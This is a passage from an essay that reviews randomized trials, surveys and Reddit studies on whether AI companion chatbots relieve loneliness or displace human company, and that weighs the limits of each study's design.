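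The console lotteries can't show the effects of social virtual reality, where people meet as avatars and may spend many hours a week together, because neither console gives players the sense of sharing a room with people who are elsewhere. Comparing heavy users with everyone else wouldn't isolate those effects either, because people with few friends nearby have more reason to join.

AI-generated worlds are newer still. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move around in, and generates the view as they go. A conventional online world is expensive to build, so a company needs many people to share it. A generated world could suit one person's tastes exactly, and that person might be its only user. The gaming studies above cannot show how much time people would spend in such a world, or what they would give up for it.

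### Achievement, company and escape

The gaming studies mostly measured hours, but people play to get better at something, to be with others, or to forget about their day, and these motives could have different effects. The evidence on achievement is indirect: Vuorre and colleagues found that people had higher well-being when they wanted to play than when they felt they had to. This suggests that a hard boss fight and a daily login reward may affect players differently, even if both count as progress in the game.

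The Japanese consoles helped the most distressed people most, which is the best clue about escape. We would expect this if games offer relief from a bad situation, and during the pandemic relief may have been all that anyone could get. The DSM-5 lists playing to escape a bad mood as a possible symptom of internet gaming disorder, so the same evening of gaming could count as a benefit in one study and a warning sign in another. Which is right probably depends on whether the person could do something about the problem they are avoiding.

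The Switch did more for mental health than the PlayStation, perhaps because it is more social. Egami and colleagues note that people often play the Switch with family or friends in the same room, whereas a typical PlayStation 5 game is for one committed player. The Switch helped younger people and non-gamers most, while the PlayStation did more for men, keen gamers and people without children. The researchers suggest that teenagers with a PlayStation may have argued more with their parents about it. However, they surveyed Switch lottery entrants in the first round and PlayStation entrants in later ones, so some of the difference between the consoles may come from the stage of the pandemic.

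Barwick and colleagues have better evidence on whether people play for company. The 2019 limit applied directly to only 8% of the students, but those with more friends under 18 cut their own app use as soon as it took effect, even though they could still play as much as they liked. They apparently wanted to play less when their friends were offline, which suggests that playing with friends had been a large part of the appeal.

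A virtual world full of people therefore does not replace company in the way the third premise requires. Four friends who play together every Thursday are spending the evening with each other, much as they would at a bowling alley. One player's wife may still mind eating alone on Thursdays, but she has lost his company to other people rather than to a machine. If a studio replaced the other three players with AI characters who were always free and never lost their tempers, he could keep the achievement and the escape, but he would be spending the evening alone.

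## Whether AI companions relieve loneliness

Psychologists define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people want and the connection they have, so someone who spends the evening alone with an AI character may not feel lonely. The main benefit defenders claim for AI companions is relief from loneliness. If companions provide it, their pull on lonely people may be no stronger than the good they do, and the second premise of the charge would fail for those users. Since 2023, several teams have run randomized experiments to test whether companions relieve loneliness, with results ranging from clear relief to apparent harm.

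Most of these studies used a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire that asks people how often they lack companionship or feel left out or isolated.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The best evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from single sessions. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot called Jessie on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and instructed it to be interesting and very talkative. In April 2023 they paid online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another worker, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

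Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among the 54 people who talked to Jessie, an AI companion, and by 7.1 points among the 46 who talked to a person. It fell by 3.1 points among the 37 who watched YouTube, which was not quite statistically significant, and rose by 4.9 points among the 58 who sat alone. Jessie's effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but respectable for 15 minutes. People also felt less lonely after talking to Jessie than they had predicted, while those who talked to a person felt about as they had predicted.

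De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person and better than YouTube. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the final version in the Journal of Consumer Research, keeps the claim that only talking to a person did as well. The data don't firmly support either comparison. The test statistics in the working paper imply that the chatbot's 3.7-point lead over YouTube has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so it could be due to chance. The margin for the comparison with a person is between 6 and 7 points, so either could be about twice as effective as the other. Only the chatbot's 11.7-point advantage over sitting alone is clear, and about two-fifths of that is because sitting alone made people lonelier.

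The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. Most of those people had trouble with one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included them again, so the exclusions are less worrying than they would normally be.

In another group, Jessie pretended to be human. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the 32 people who believed it. This fits the earlier finding that people feel more heard when they think a person wrote the message. But the evidence is weak, because the analysis left out the 63% who did not believe Jessie was human, and trusting people may respond differently to any conversation.

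In another experiment, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one had the largest. De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's competence did. So the benefit seems to depend on the impression of being understood, which is the part critics call unreal.

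They then ran a week-long study in April 2024. In it, 314 people finished seven daily conversations of about 15 minutes, while 362 in a control group only filled in a short daily survey. Loneliness again fell after people talked to the chatbot, and this continued through the week. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because the sessions took much longer. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would make it look better than it was, although the researchers report several checks for this.

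### Several weeks of daily use

The results change when researchers give the comparison group an activity and wait longer before measuring. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the 78 remaining Replika users did not differ significantly from the 77 remaining players in loneliness or social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and place in a community.

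With groups of this size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one De Freitas and colleagues measured after 15 minutes. The result therefore rules out a large lasting benefit or harm, but not a small one.

One difference was that, after one week and after two, the Replika group agreed more strongly that they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with people. That could mean Replika encouraged its users to be sociable, but the questions asked about needing company "right now", so it could equally mean that Replika left them feeling a lack of company.

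Guingrich and Graziano also asked whether the daily task had helped or harmed people's relationships. Participants who thought Replika had a more humanlike mind reported that it had helped more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day, but they did not score higher on social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire did not measure, or the sense of having a companion may have made them feel that their social lives were improving when they were not.

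*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up four weeks later, Replika had been less habit-forming than the word games it was compared with.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues made the most useful comparison, because they tested a chatbot against both a human partner and a minimal activity. They recruited 296 first-term university students, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would.

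Students did report less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. A chatbot can apparently cheer people up without making them less lonely, which makes sense if loneliness is a judgment people make about their relationships as well as a feeling.

Sam expressed more empathy than the peers, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a peer. Li suggests that giving support makes people feel they matter, and that chatbots offer no chance to give it. This would lend some practical weight to Helton's argument that nobody can look after a chatbot for its own sake. A simpler explanation is that the peer was a potential friend. Two first-years who have texted for two weeks can meet for lunch, and students in these pairs were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. The published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger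 Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, calls the result "initial evidence". That seems right, since this is one study of students at a time of life when people make friends unusually easily.

In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, Fang and colleagues combined the three kinds of topic with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, which made nine conditions. They first reported slightly more loneliness with personal topics, but in the abstract they revised in October 2025, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use ChatGPT more, however, had worse outcomes. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether using one is better than not using one. The British trial that compared warm and cold models has the same limit, and also found no difference in emotional or social health.

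### Starting and stopping

The largest experiment so far suggests that AI companions do not relieve loneliness. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The group assigned the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the others, and ate more dinners alone.

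The effects may be quite small. According to the economists' plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of about two points on a ten-point scale, as it often does, that is roughly an eighth of a point. A change this small matters if it happens to millions of people, but no individual would notice it. However, the planned analysis compares everyone told to chat, including people who ignored the instruction, with everyone else. As with the Japanese console lotteries, the effect on those who changed their behaviour would be larger.

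Fréget and colleagues had suggested in advance that daily conversations might either help people express their worries and get useful responses, or encourage rumination, going over the same problems without resolving them. The results fit rumination better. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a chatbot might also reinforce someone's grievances and leave them slightly less inclined to call a friend or go out.

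This explanation complicates the trial's result, because the treatment group talked to a chatbot and also had to think about their feelings, goals and concerns every day for a month, which the control group was not asked to do. Keeping a diary of personal troubles might have made the treatment group just as miserable, in which case the chatbot was not the cause. A third group writing about the same topics on paper would have tested this.

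People in the treatment group nevertheless found their conversations pleasant, and on average rated them more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. A company that looked only at these ratings would conclude the conversations were going well.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood did not improve.

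In a survey two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 people responded, and the two-week group said they were still using AI less, so the difference may not be a lasting effect of a short break.

Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of these people, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the small requests for help that bring people into contact, such as asking a coworker how to word an email. About 8% of participants' comments on their social lives mentioned turning to people for things they would have asked an AI. If this is the main reason for the effect, the effect applies to coding assistants as much as to companions and has little to do with pleasing unreality.

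Participants in the trial knew what they were giving up, and many people have heard that screens make them lonely, so some may have reported what they expected to feel. The one-day group reduces this problem but does not remove it. Heavier daily users did not benefit more from stopping, although they should have if AI use caused loneliness in proportion to the time spent. People who had held accounts for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Ayrin was paying more than that to keep Leo, so she is unlikely to have signed up.

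Still, asking people to start personal conversations with AI made them lonelier in one trial, and stopping people from using AI made them less lonely in the other. Because the trials have different flaws, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### The comparison-group problem

An experiment can measure a chatbot's effect only relative to what the other group does, so the table lists the results by what the chatbot was compared with. Two of the experiments appear more than once.

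| Compared with | Trial | People compared | Length | Loneliness of the chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting alone | De Freitas and colleagues | 112 | 15 minutes | Lower by 11.7 points out of 100 |
| A short daily survey | De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 7 days | Fell after conversations throughout the week |
| Watching YouTube | De Freitas and colleagues | 91 | 15 minutes | Lower by 3.7 points, possibly by chance |
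| Word games | Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 21 days | No significant difference |
| One-sentence journal | Li and colleagues | 296 in three groups | 14 days | No better |
| Other topics or voices | Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | No significant difference |
| Life as usual | Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Higher |
| Giving up AI | Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days | Higher by 0.10 standard deviations |
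| Chatting with a stranger | De Freitas and colleagues | 100 | 15 minutes | About the same |
| Texting a fellow student | Li and colleagues | 296 in three groups | 14 days | Higher |

In the 15-minute experiment, the same chatbot conversations look much better than sitting alone, slightly better than YouTube and not notably better than talking to a person. The right comparison for a particular user is whatever she would otherwise have done, which varies from night to night. Researchers don't know what that is, though the user may.

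The French trial compared chatbot use with "life as usual", which is a good reason to take it seriously. Usual life comes closest to an average of these alternatives, since it includes evenings with friends as well as evenings of television. This comparison is the relevant one for a government deciding whether to encourage the whole population to confide in chatbots. It is less helpful to someone who usually has no one to talk to.

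### Minutes and weeks

The length of the experiments explains much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose a widower's loneliness score is 40 every evening, falls to 33 after he talks to a companion, and returns to 40 by the next evening. A researcher who measures it before and after each conversation will find relief every day throughout the study, while one who measures it only at the beginning and end of the month will find no effect. Both would be right, because each conversation relieves his loneliness for less than a day.

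De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured relief of this kind, while Guingrich and Graziano, Li and colleagues, and the French economists looked for a change in how lonely people were in general. A single session can therefore help even though a month of sessions does not. Every conversation could even provide relief while the user's general loneliness slowly rises, for example because they go out less. That would reconcile the week-long trial with the French one, but nobody has yet measured both short-term relief and general loneliness in the same people over several months.

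What people talked about may also matter. Jessie's instructions were to be upbeat and entertaining, and its users could chat about anything. The French participants had to discuss personal matters every day, even when they had nothing on their minds. A cheerful conversation about a holiday seems less likely to cause rumination than a daily review of one's worries.

Improvements in the models probably do not explain the disagreement. Jessie ran on technology from 2022 but produced the most favourable results. The French participants used whatever AI they liked in 2026 and ended up lonelier.

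### Who took part, and who chose to use more

None of these trials selected participants for loneliness. This makes a benefit harder to detect, because people who are not very lonely have little loneliness to relieve. A general sample can also hide opposite effects. If companions helped the loneliest tenth of users by 0.3 standard deviations and harmed everyone else by 0.1, the average effect would be a harm of 0.06. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare participants who were more and less lonely at the start, which is the right analysis, and their trial is large enough for it.

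First-term students are at high risk of loneliness, so the participants in the study by Li and colleagues are the closest match to the people that companion companies say they help. But unlike most lonely people, these students lived among thousands of others who also wanted friends.

The OpenAI and MIT trial shows only a correlation between heavy use and bad outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Year-long observational studies, such as the one Hedrih (2026) describes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, suggest that loneliness leads to chatbot use and that chatbot use also leads to loneliness.

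The French trial makes it more plausible that use causes some of the harm, because participants were randomly assigned to be asked to talk or not. But those asked to talk were asked to have only one short conversation a day, so the trial gives no direct evidence about heavy use.

### The case for companions

Defenders of companions can accept nearly all of these results. Their best argument is that companions help when no person is available. At three in the morning, the alternative is usually lying awake, and the chatbot did best when it was compared with sitting alone. Relief is still worth having if it lasts only an hour. Nobody thinks people are being fooled when they take painkillers for a chronic bad back without expecting a cure.

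The finding that people underestimate this relief also supports the defence of AI companions. If people who have never tried one expect too little from it, some lonely people are missing a cheap source of comfort.

Some groups may benefit more than the average participant. Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, thinks companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. But the pilot was not a randomized trial, and people tend to join such a programme when they feel especially lonely, so some would have improved anyway.

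App reviews also suggest that many lonely people feel Replika helps them. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned it averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. This is weak evidence that the app relieves loneliness, because users who got nothing from it may have deleted it without writing a review, and people can enjoy conversations that don't help them, as the French participants did.

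The most serious reply to the defence is that loneliness is useful, because its unpleasantness pushes people to look for company. A companion that eases it every evening could leave someone comfortable enough to stop looking, as a painkiller can let a person keep walking on a broken foot. The extra dinners alone in France fit this worry, but Guingrich and Graziano's trial does not, since for two weeks its Replika users wanted company more than the people playing word games did. The reply is also much weaker for someone who has looked for company for years without success, because the discomfort no longer serves its purpose.

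### People with no one to talk to

The case for AI companions is best for people who are housebound, recently widowed, or living far from anyone they know, but the trials provide the least evidence about these people. No experiment described here specifically recruited people who had no human alternative. All of the experiments recruited people who could complete online surveys, and most required a daily task for weeks, which probably excluded some of the most depressed and disorganized people.

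Results may well differ for such people. Someone who already eats every dinner alone cannot lose shared dinners, which was one apparent harm in the French trial. The loss of small everyday contacts that Zhao and colleagues describe would also be smaller. But rumination could be worse, because no friend would be around to change the subject or point out that they had told the chatbot only one side of a quarrel.

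An isolated person may also have a human alternative that is easy to overlook. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers telephone people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, depending on each person's preference. Li and colleagues arranged human contact with only a free messaging app and a list of students. Many isolated people lack company because no one has organized it for them, and a cheap chatbot could make a council or care home less inclined to try. Until someone does organize it, though, an isolated person's alternative to the AI companion is television rather than human company.

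A trial could randomly assign isolated people to an AI companion, regular phone calls from a person, or a waiting list. It would need to last at least six months and record how often participants saw other people, as well as how they felt before and after each conversation. If the companion did nearly as well as the calls, its low cost would be a strong argument for offering it where callers are scarce. If it did no better than the waiting list, companies would have little basis for selling it to these people as a remedy for loneliness, even if they enjoyed the conversations.

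## Whether AI companions displace other people

An AI companion could reduce the time its user spends with other people whether or not it makes the user less lonely. A woman might drop her friends for a chatbot and feel content, or still see them every week and feel as lonely as ever. The charge's third premise, displacement, covers both relationships and work, but researchers who study companions have mostly asked about relationships.

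### Three explanations for one habit

Suppose a man reports in a survey that he talks to an AI companion for two hours every night and sees friends about once a month. He would give the same answers in three different situations. He may have seen friends every week until he installed the app, which would be displacement. He may have seen them once a month for years and installed the app because he wanted more company, which psychologists call compensation. Or he may be shy, and talking to the companion is giving him the confidence to see people more often, which would be practice.

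To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often he saw friends before and after he started using the app. Displacement predicts that contact falls once he starts, practice predicts that it rises, and compensation predicts that it was already low. Even then, something else, such as depression, could have caused both his use of the app and the change in contact, and only a randomized trial can rule that out. The explanations can also be true together. He could install the app because he is lonely, then stop returning calls because he has something to talk to.

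Defenders of companions need to show that a companion makes up for part of what lonely people lack. Compensation in this sense isn't enough, because lonely people can turn to things that don't help them. If companions do help in this way, the association between using one for company and well-being should be more positive among people with few friends than among people with many.

Two randomized trials provide some evidence that AI use displaces time with other people. French participants who had daily AI conversations ate more dinners alone, and Americans who gave up AI assistants saw more people in person. Neither intervention lasted more than a month, so the evidence about longer use is observational.

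### Character.AI users and their friends

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. It asked them why they used the chatbots, how many friends and relatives they were close to, and how their lives were going. Of these users, 237 also donated their chat histories, a total of 4,664 sessions.

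People with fewer close contacts were more likely to say they used chatbots mainly for companionship, and they confided more in the chatbots. Both results fit the idea that people use chatbots to make up for having few close contacts, but the link with companionship was weak. The number of close contacts, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to give that reason.

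People who used the chatbots for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale of well-being than people who used them just as intensely for other reasons. The donated chats suggest that at least some of this unhappiness came before the chatbot. Of the conversations in which users revealed the most about themselves, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One Character.AI user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents as a child and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent".

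It is also hard to decide which chats count as companionship. Few users said companionship was their main purpose, yet the researchers' software detected users seeking emotional or social support in 80% of the donated sessions. In one example from the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the user asks a wise and experienced being for the strength to carry on their legacy in an ongoing conflict. The request sounds a lot like a line from a fantasy story, so the 80% probably includes a good deal of fiction.

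Zhang and colleagues then tested whether AI companions make up for missing friends, which defenders of these products need to be true. They found no sign that using a chatbot for companionship weakened the link between having few close contacts and being unhappy, and the data favoured no effect by about 6.5 to 1. This counts against the idea, although a single survey cannot show how these people would have felt without the chatbot.

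Another of their results is kinder to companions than the published summaries suggest. According to Stanford HAI, intense use among people with small social networks went with poor well-being. The paper's own regression shows something different. Leaving out age, gender and so on, it estimates well-being as

0.25I + 0.51F − 0.11IF

plus a constant, where I is the intensity of chatbot use and F is the number of close contacts, both in standard deviations from the average. For someone with few contacts (F = −1), a one-unit rise in intensity goes with a gain of 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 points. For someone with many (F = 1), the gain is only 0.14. People with few contacts were less happy overall, but the heavy users among them were happier than the light users.

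Zhang and colleagues read the negative last term as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friends. The term fits equally well with chatbots helping people with few friends the most. Both readings are uncertain because the intensity scale includes questions about whether people are proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. A high score therefore partly measures enthusiasm, and enthusiastic people may be happier for other reasons.

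### Twelve months later

In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same group followed up with Character.AI users after about a year. They surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them at the follow-up, when they also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people. The standardized coefficients were −0.17 for intensity of use, −0.14 for companionship and −0.15 for confiding in the chatbot. A coefficient of −0.17 means people one standard deviation higher in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, after adjusting for other differences. The tendency is real but weak, and many heavy users still saw a lot of people.

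People who spent less time in company also had lower well-being, with a coefficient of about 0.15. The researchers multiplied the two coefficients to estimate how much chatbot use might lower well-being by reducing time in company. The result was about −0.02 for each kind of engagement, a drop of roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. No one would notice such a difference in their own life, though the average could be this small even if a few people had lost most of their friends.

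The timing is a more serious problem than the size. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only at the follow-up, in the same survey that measured later chatbot use, so they cannot tell whether anyone's contact with other people had fallen. A user who dropped her friends during the year would look the same as one who had never had many. The researchers adjusted for people's initial well-being and chatbot use, which makes some other explanations less likely but does not make up for the lack of an initial measure of contact.

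Their data also show little sign of a delayed effect. Initial use had no significant link with well-being a year later, except through later use. They also estimated people's use between the two surveys, and its link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey's figures. This would happen if people who feel bad use chatbots more at the time, but also if companions did harm and only recent use mattered.

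Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform. The most intense chatbot users were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. The researchers applied a standard correction for this, but it cannot show what happened to the people who dropped out. They may include heavy users whose lives got much worse or who were busy with friends.

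The change in chatbot use itself is clearer. Of the 439 participants who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. It seems common for people to stop within a year, and also for people who started for another reason to continue for company. Those who used the chatbots heavily at the start were more likely to continue.

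The time spent with a companion also limits how much time with other people a typical user could lose directly. At the start of the study, the average answer about daily use fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes". Half an hour a day could replace dinner with a partner, but it could just as easily replace television. To do much more damage, a companion would have to affect people in some other way, such as making them less inclined to make plans with others.

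If AI companions did displace other people, the user would not be the only one affected. About 59% of the original sample had a romantic partner, and Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone moves their attention to a chatbot, the people around them lose company too. A study of users' well-being would miss this loss, since a husband might be quite happy with his AI companion while his wife goes without company.

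### Which comes first

Repeated surveys of the same people give better evidence about whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered them all. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had recently used a chatbot socially, which included asking it for advice on life decisions.

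People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, as we would expect if people use them to compensate for isolation. People who increased their chatbot use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Isolation and chatbot use could each increase the other, but average use did not rise over the year, so there was no escalating cycle across the group as a whole.

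The evidence is weaker for the second half of this loop, in which chatbot use predicts isolation. Folk and Dunn found this link when they measured isolation with a single question, but it was not significant when they used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more later. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, for *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that the broader measure reflects a more stable self-image, which four months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change. That is plausible, but chance is also a fair explanation when two measures of much the same thing disagree, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

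People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later, but they did not turn to chatbots more. This complicates the idea of compensation, because if people readily used chatbots to replace lost company, they should do so after a breakup. Those who had breakups may have called their friends instead, or a brief spell of chatbot use may have ended within the four months.

The study also measured people's feelings, not how much contact they had with others. People can feel more isolated while seeing their friends as often as before, perhaps because a chatbot that always agrees has made those friends seem less attentive. That would be harmful, but it would not be displacement. The wider literature has the same problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found chatbot use and loneliness each linked to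 the other, but this doesn't show how much less time, if any, users spent with other people.

Valeria Pfeifer combined 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people wore devices that recorded short stretches of their day. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the number of words people spoke aloud per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28%. Chatbots cannot be the cause, because ChatGPT did not exist until 2022. Anyone who blames companions for a later drop will have to show that they added to the existing decline. Researchers could test this by having people wear similar recorders for a few weeks before and after they start using a companion.

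### Rehearsing for a real conversation

The best evidence that talking to an AI can work as practice for talking to people comes from an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn. As the Association for Psychological Science describes it, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

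Rehearsing with an agreeable chatbot did not seem to make the real person disappointing, since participants rated the real conversations about the same whether or not they went as rehearsed. Dunn thinks the main benefit of rehearsing was working out how to start.

This shows that a chatbot can encourage people to talk to each other, which we would not expect from the displacement account. But the result does not easily extend to companions, because the participants were using the AI to prepare to talk to a particular person. Someone who chats with a companion every night about nothing in particular has no such conversation to prepare for, and may prefer to talk to the companion. The comparison also doesn't show whether the AI was necessary, since ten minutes of planning with pen and paper might have worked as well.

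### Claims of addiction

AI companions could displace people through addiction, since addicted users might keep chatting even when they wanted to go out. A University of British Columbia team examined 334 Reddit posts whose writers called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared that they were. Neuroscience News' *The Rise of AI Chatbot Addiction* describes three patterns that the team presented at the CHI 2026 conference: roleplay and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Some writers could not stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one reported chest pain when not chatting. Some also reported damage to their work, studies or relationships.

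These accounts are worth taking seriously, but they cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers looked for people who were already worried. They also cover more than companionship. For example, staying up until three in the morning asking a chatbot questions is a problem, but it has little to do with pleasing unreality.

Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports a similar study of 318 posts by teenagers. The study found all six components of a standard model of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to improve mood, escalating use, distress when stopping, relapse, and conflict. Preoccupation is the closest to displacement because it included growing more attached to the bots in place of people. But this describes the teenagers' feelings and does not show whether they spent less time with other people.

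How people stop using companion chatbots is more informative. In the University of British Columbia study, building real-world relationships did most to reduce dependence among people who had become attached to a chatbot. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) found that teenagers often stopped when they recognized the harm or got involved in offline life again. For these users, human company seems to have displaced the chatbot. This fits compensation well, since people who use a chatbot only because they lack something better should give it up once they find it. The findings are less reassuring for people whose chatbot use keeps them from meeting others.

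*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and sorted the chatbots into ten roles. Disruption to daily life, including damaged relationships, came up more often with chatbots that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with romantic partners. The study linked romantic partners more with changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Perhaps people let a coach influence real decisions but keep a fictional boyfriend in a separate part of their lives.

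That explanation is speculative, and so are the percentages to some extent. Agarwal and colleagues inferred signs of addiction from what people wrote, without interviewing or diagnosing anyone. From the Character.AI community they took only popular posts, which probably favours dramatic stories. They also relabelled tolerance, one component of the addiction model, as "attachment to chatbot". Tolerance means needing more of something to get the same effect, and people can be attached to something without needing more of it.

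Critics think the idea of chatbot addiction is premature. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that there is too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or become unable to function. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, notes that no official diagnosis exists and that many studies use criteria from research on gaming or social media. On questionnaires based on these criteria, someone who needs ChatGPT for their job can score much the same as someone who cannot sleep without saying goodnight to it.

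As the critics say, frequent use and strong feelings do not amount to addiction, but some of the Reddit writers are plainly in trouble. A sensible position for now is that a minority of users have a serious problem with chatbots, and that researchers do not know how large that minority is or whether "addiction" is the best name for the problem.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a narrower test, based on whether a person can adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, or whether the loss leads to lasting distress and interferes with daily life. By that standard, Ayrin's 56 hours in one week would matter less than how easily she later drifted away from Leo. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.

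Chat logs support distinguishing reliance from harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues examined 114 conversations from Replika and Character.AI users, excluding pure storytelling. In 63% of them, the user showed at least one behaviour that might indicate overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support. Harm to the user or their relationships was visible in 12 conversations (10.5%). The true figure could be higher, because logs don't record what users skipped in order to chat, such as a dinner. Among the logs with usable dates, half covered less than about two and a half hours, which is too short to show a friendship fading.

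### Who gains and who loses

People who use AI companions differ in how much human company they already have, and the same product could widen or narrow that gap. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer close contacts were more likely to give companionship as their main purpose for using chatbots, and non-binary users were about 18 percentage points more likely than women to do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in marginalized groups may turn to chatbots when they have limited support offline. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a Danish study in which high-school students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than students who did not use chatbots.

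These people stand to gain the most if companions help, but they are also the most exposed to any harm because they use companions most for company. Confident people with many friends may be better placed to use a chatbot to prepare for a conversation they will actually have, as participants in the rehearsal experiment did.

Loneliness might also make people more susceptible. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* surveyed 666 companion users in China and found that those who saw the AI as more humanlike were more dependent on it, especially if they were lonely. But loneliness made no such difference among users of dedicated companion or character platforms, where one would most expect it to. The study surveyed people only once and did not measure whether they had replaced human relationships with AI.

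Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. The comparison suggests that displacement may harm the most isolated users least.

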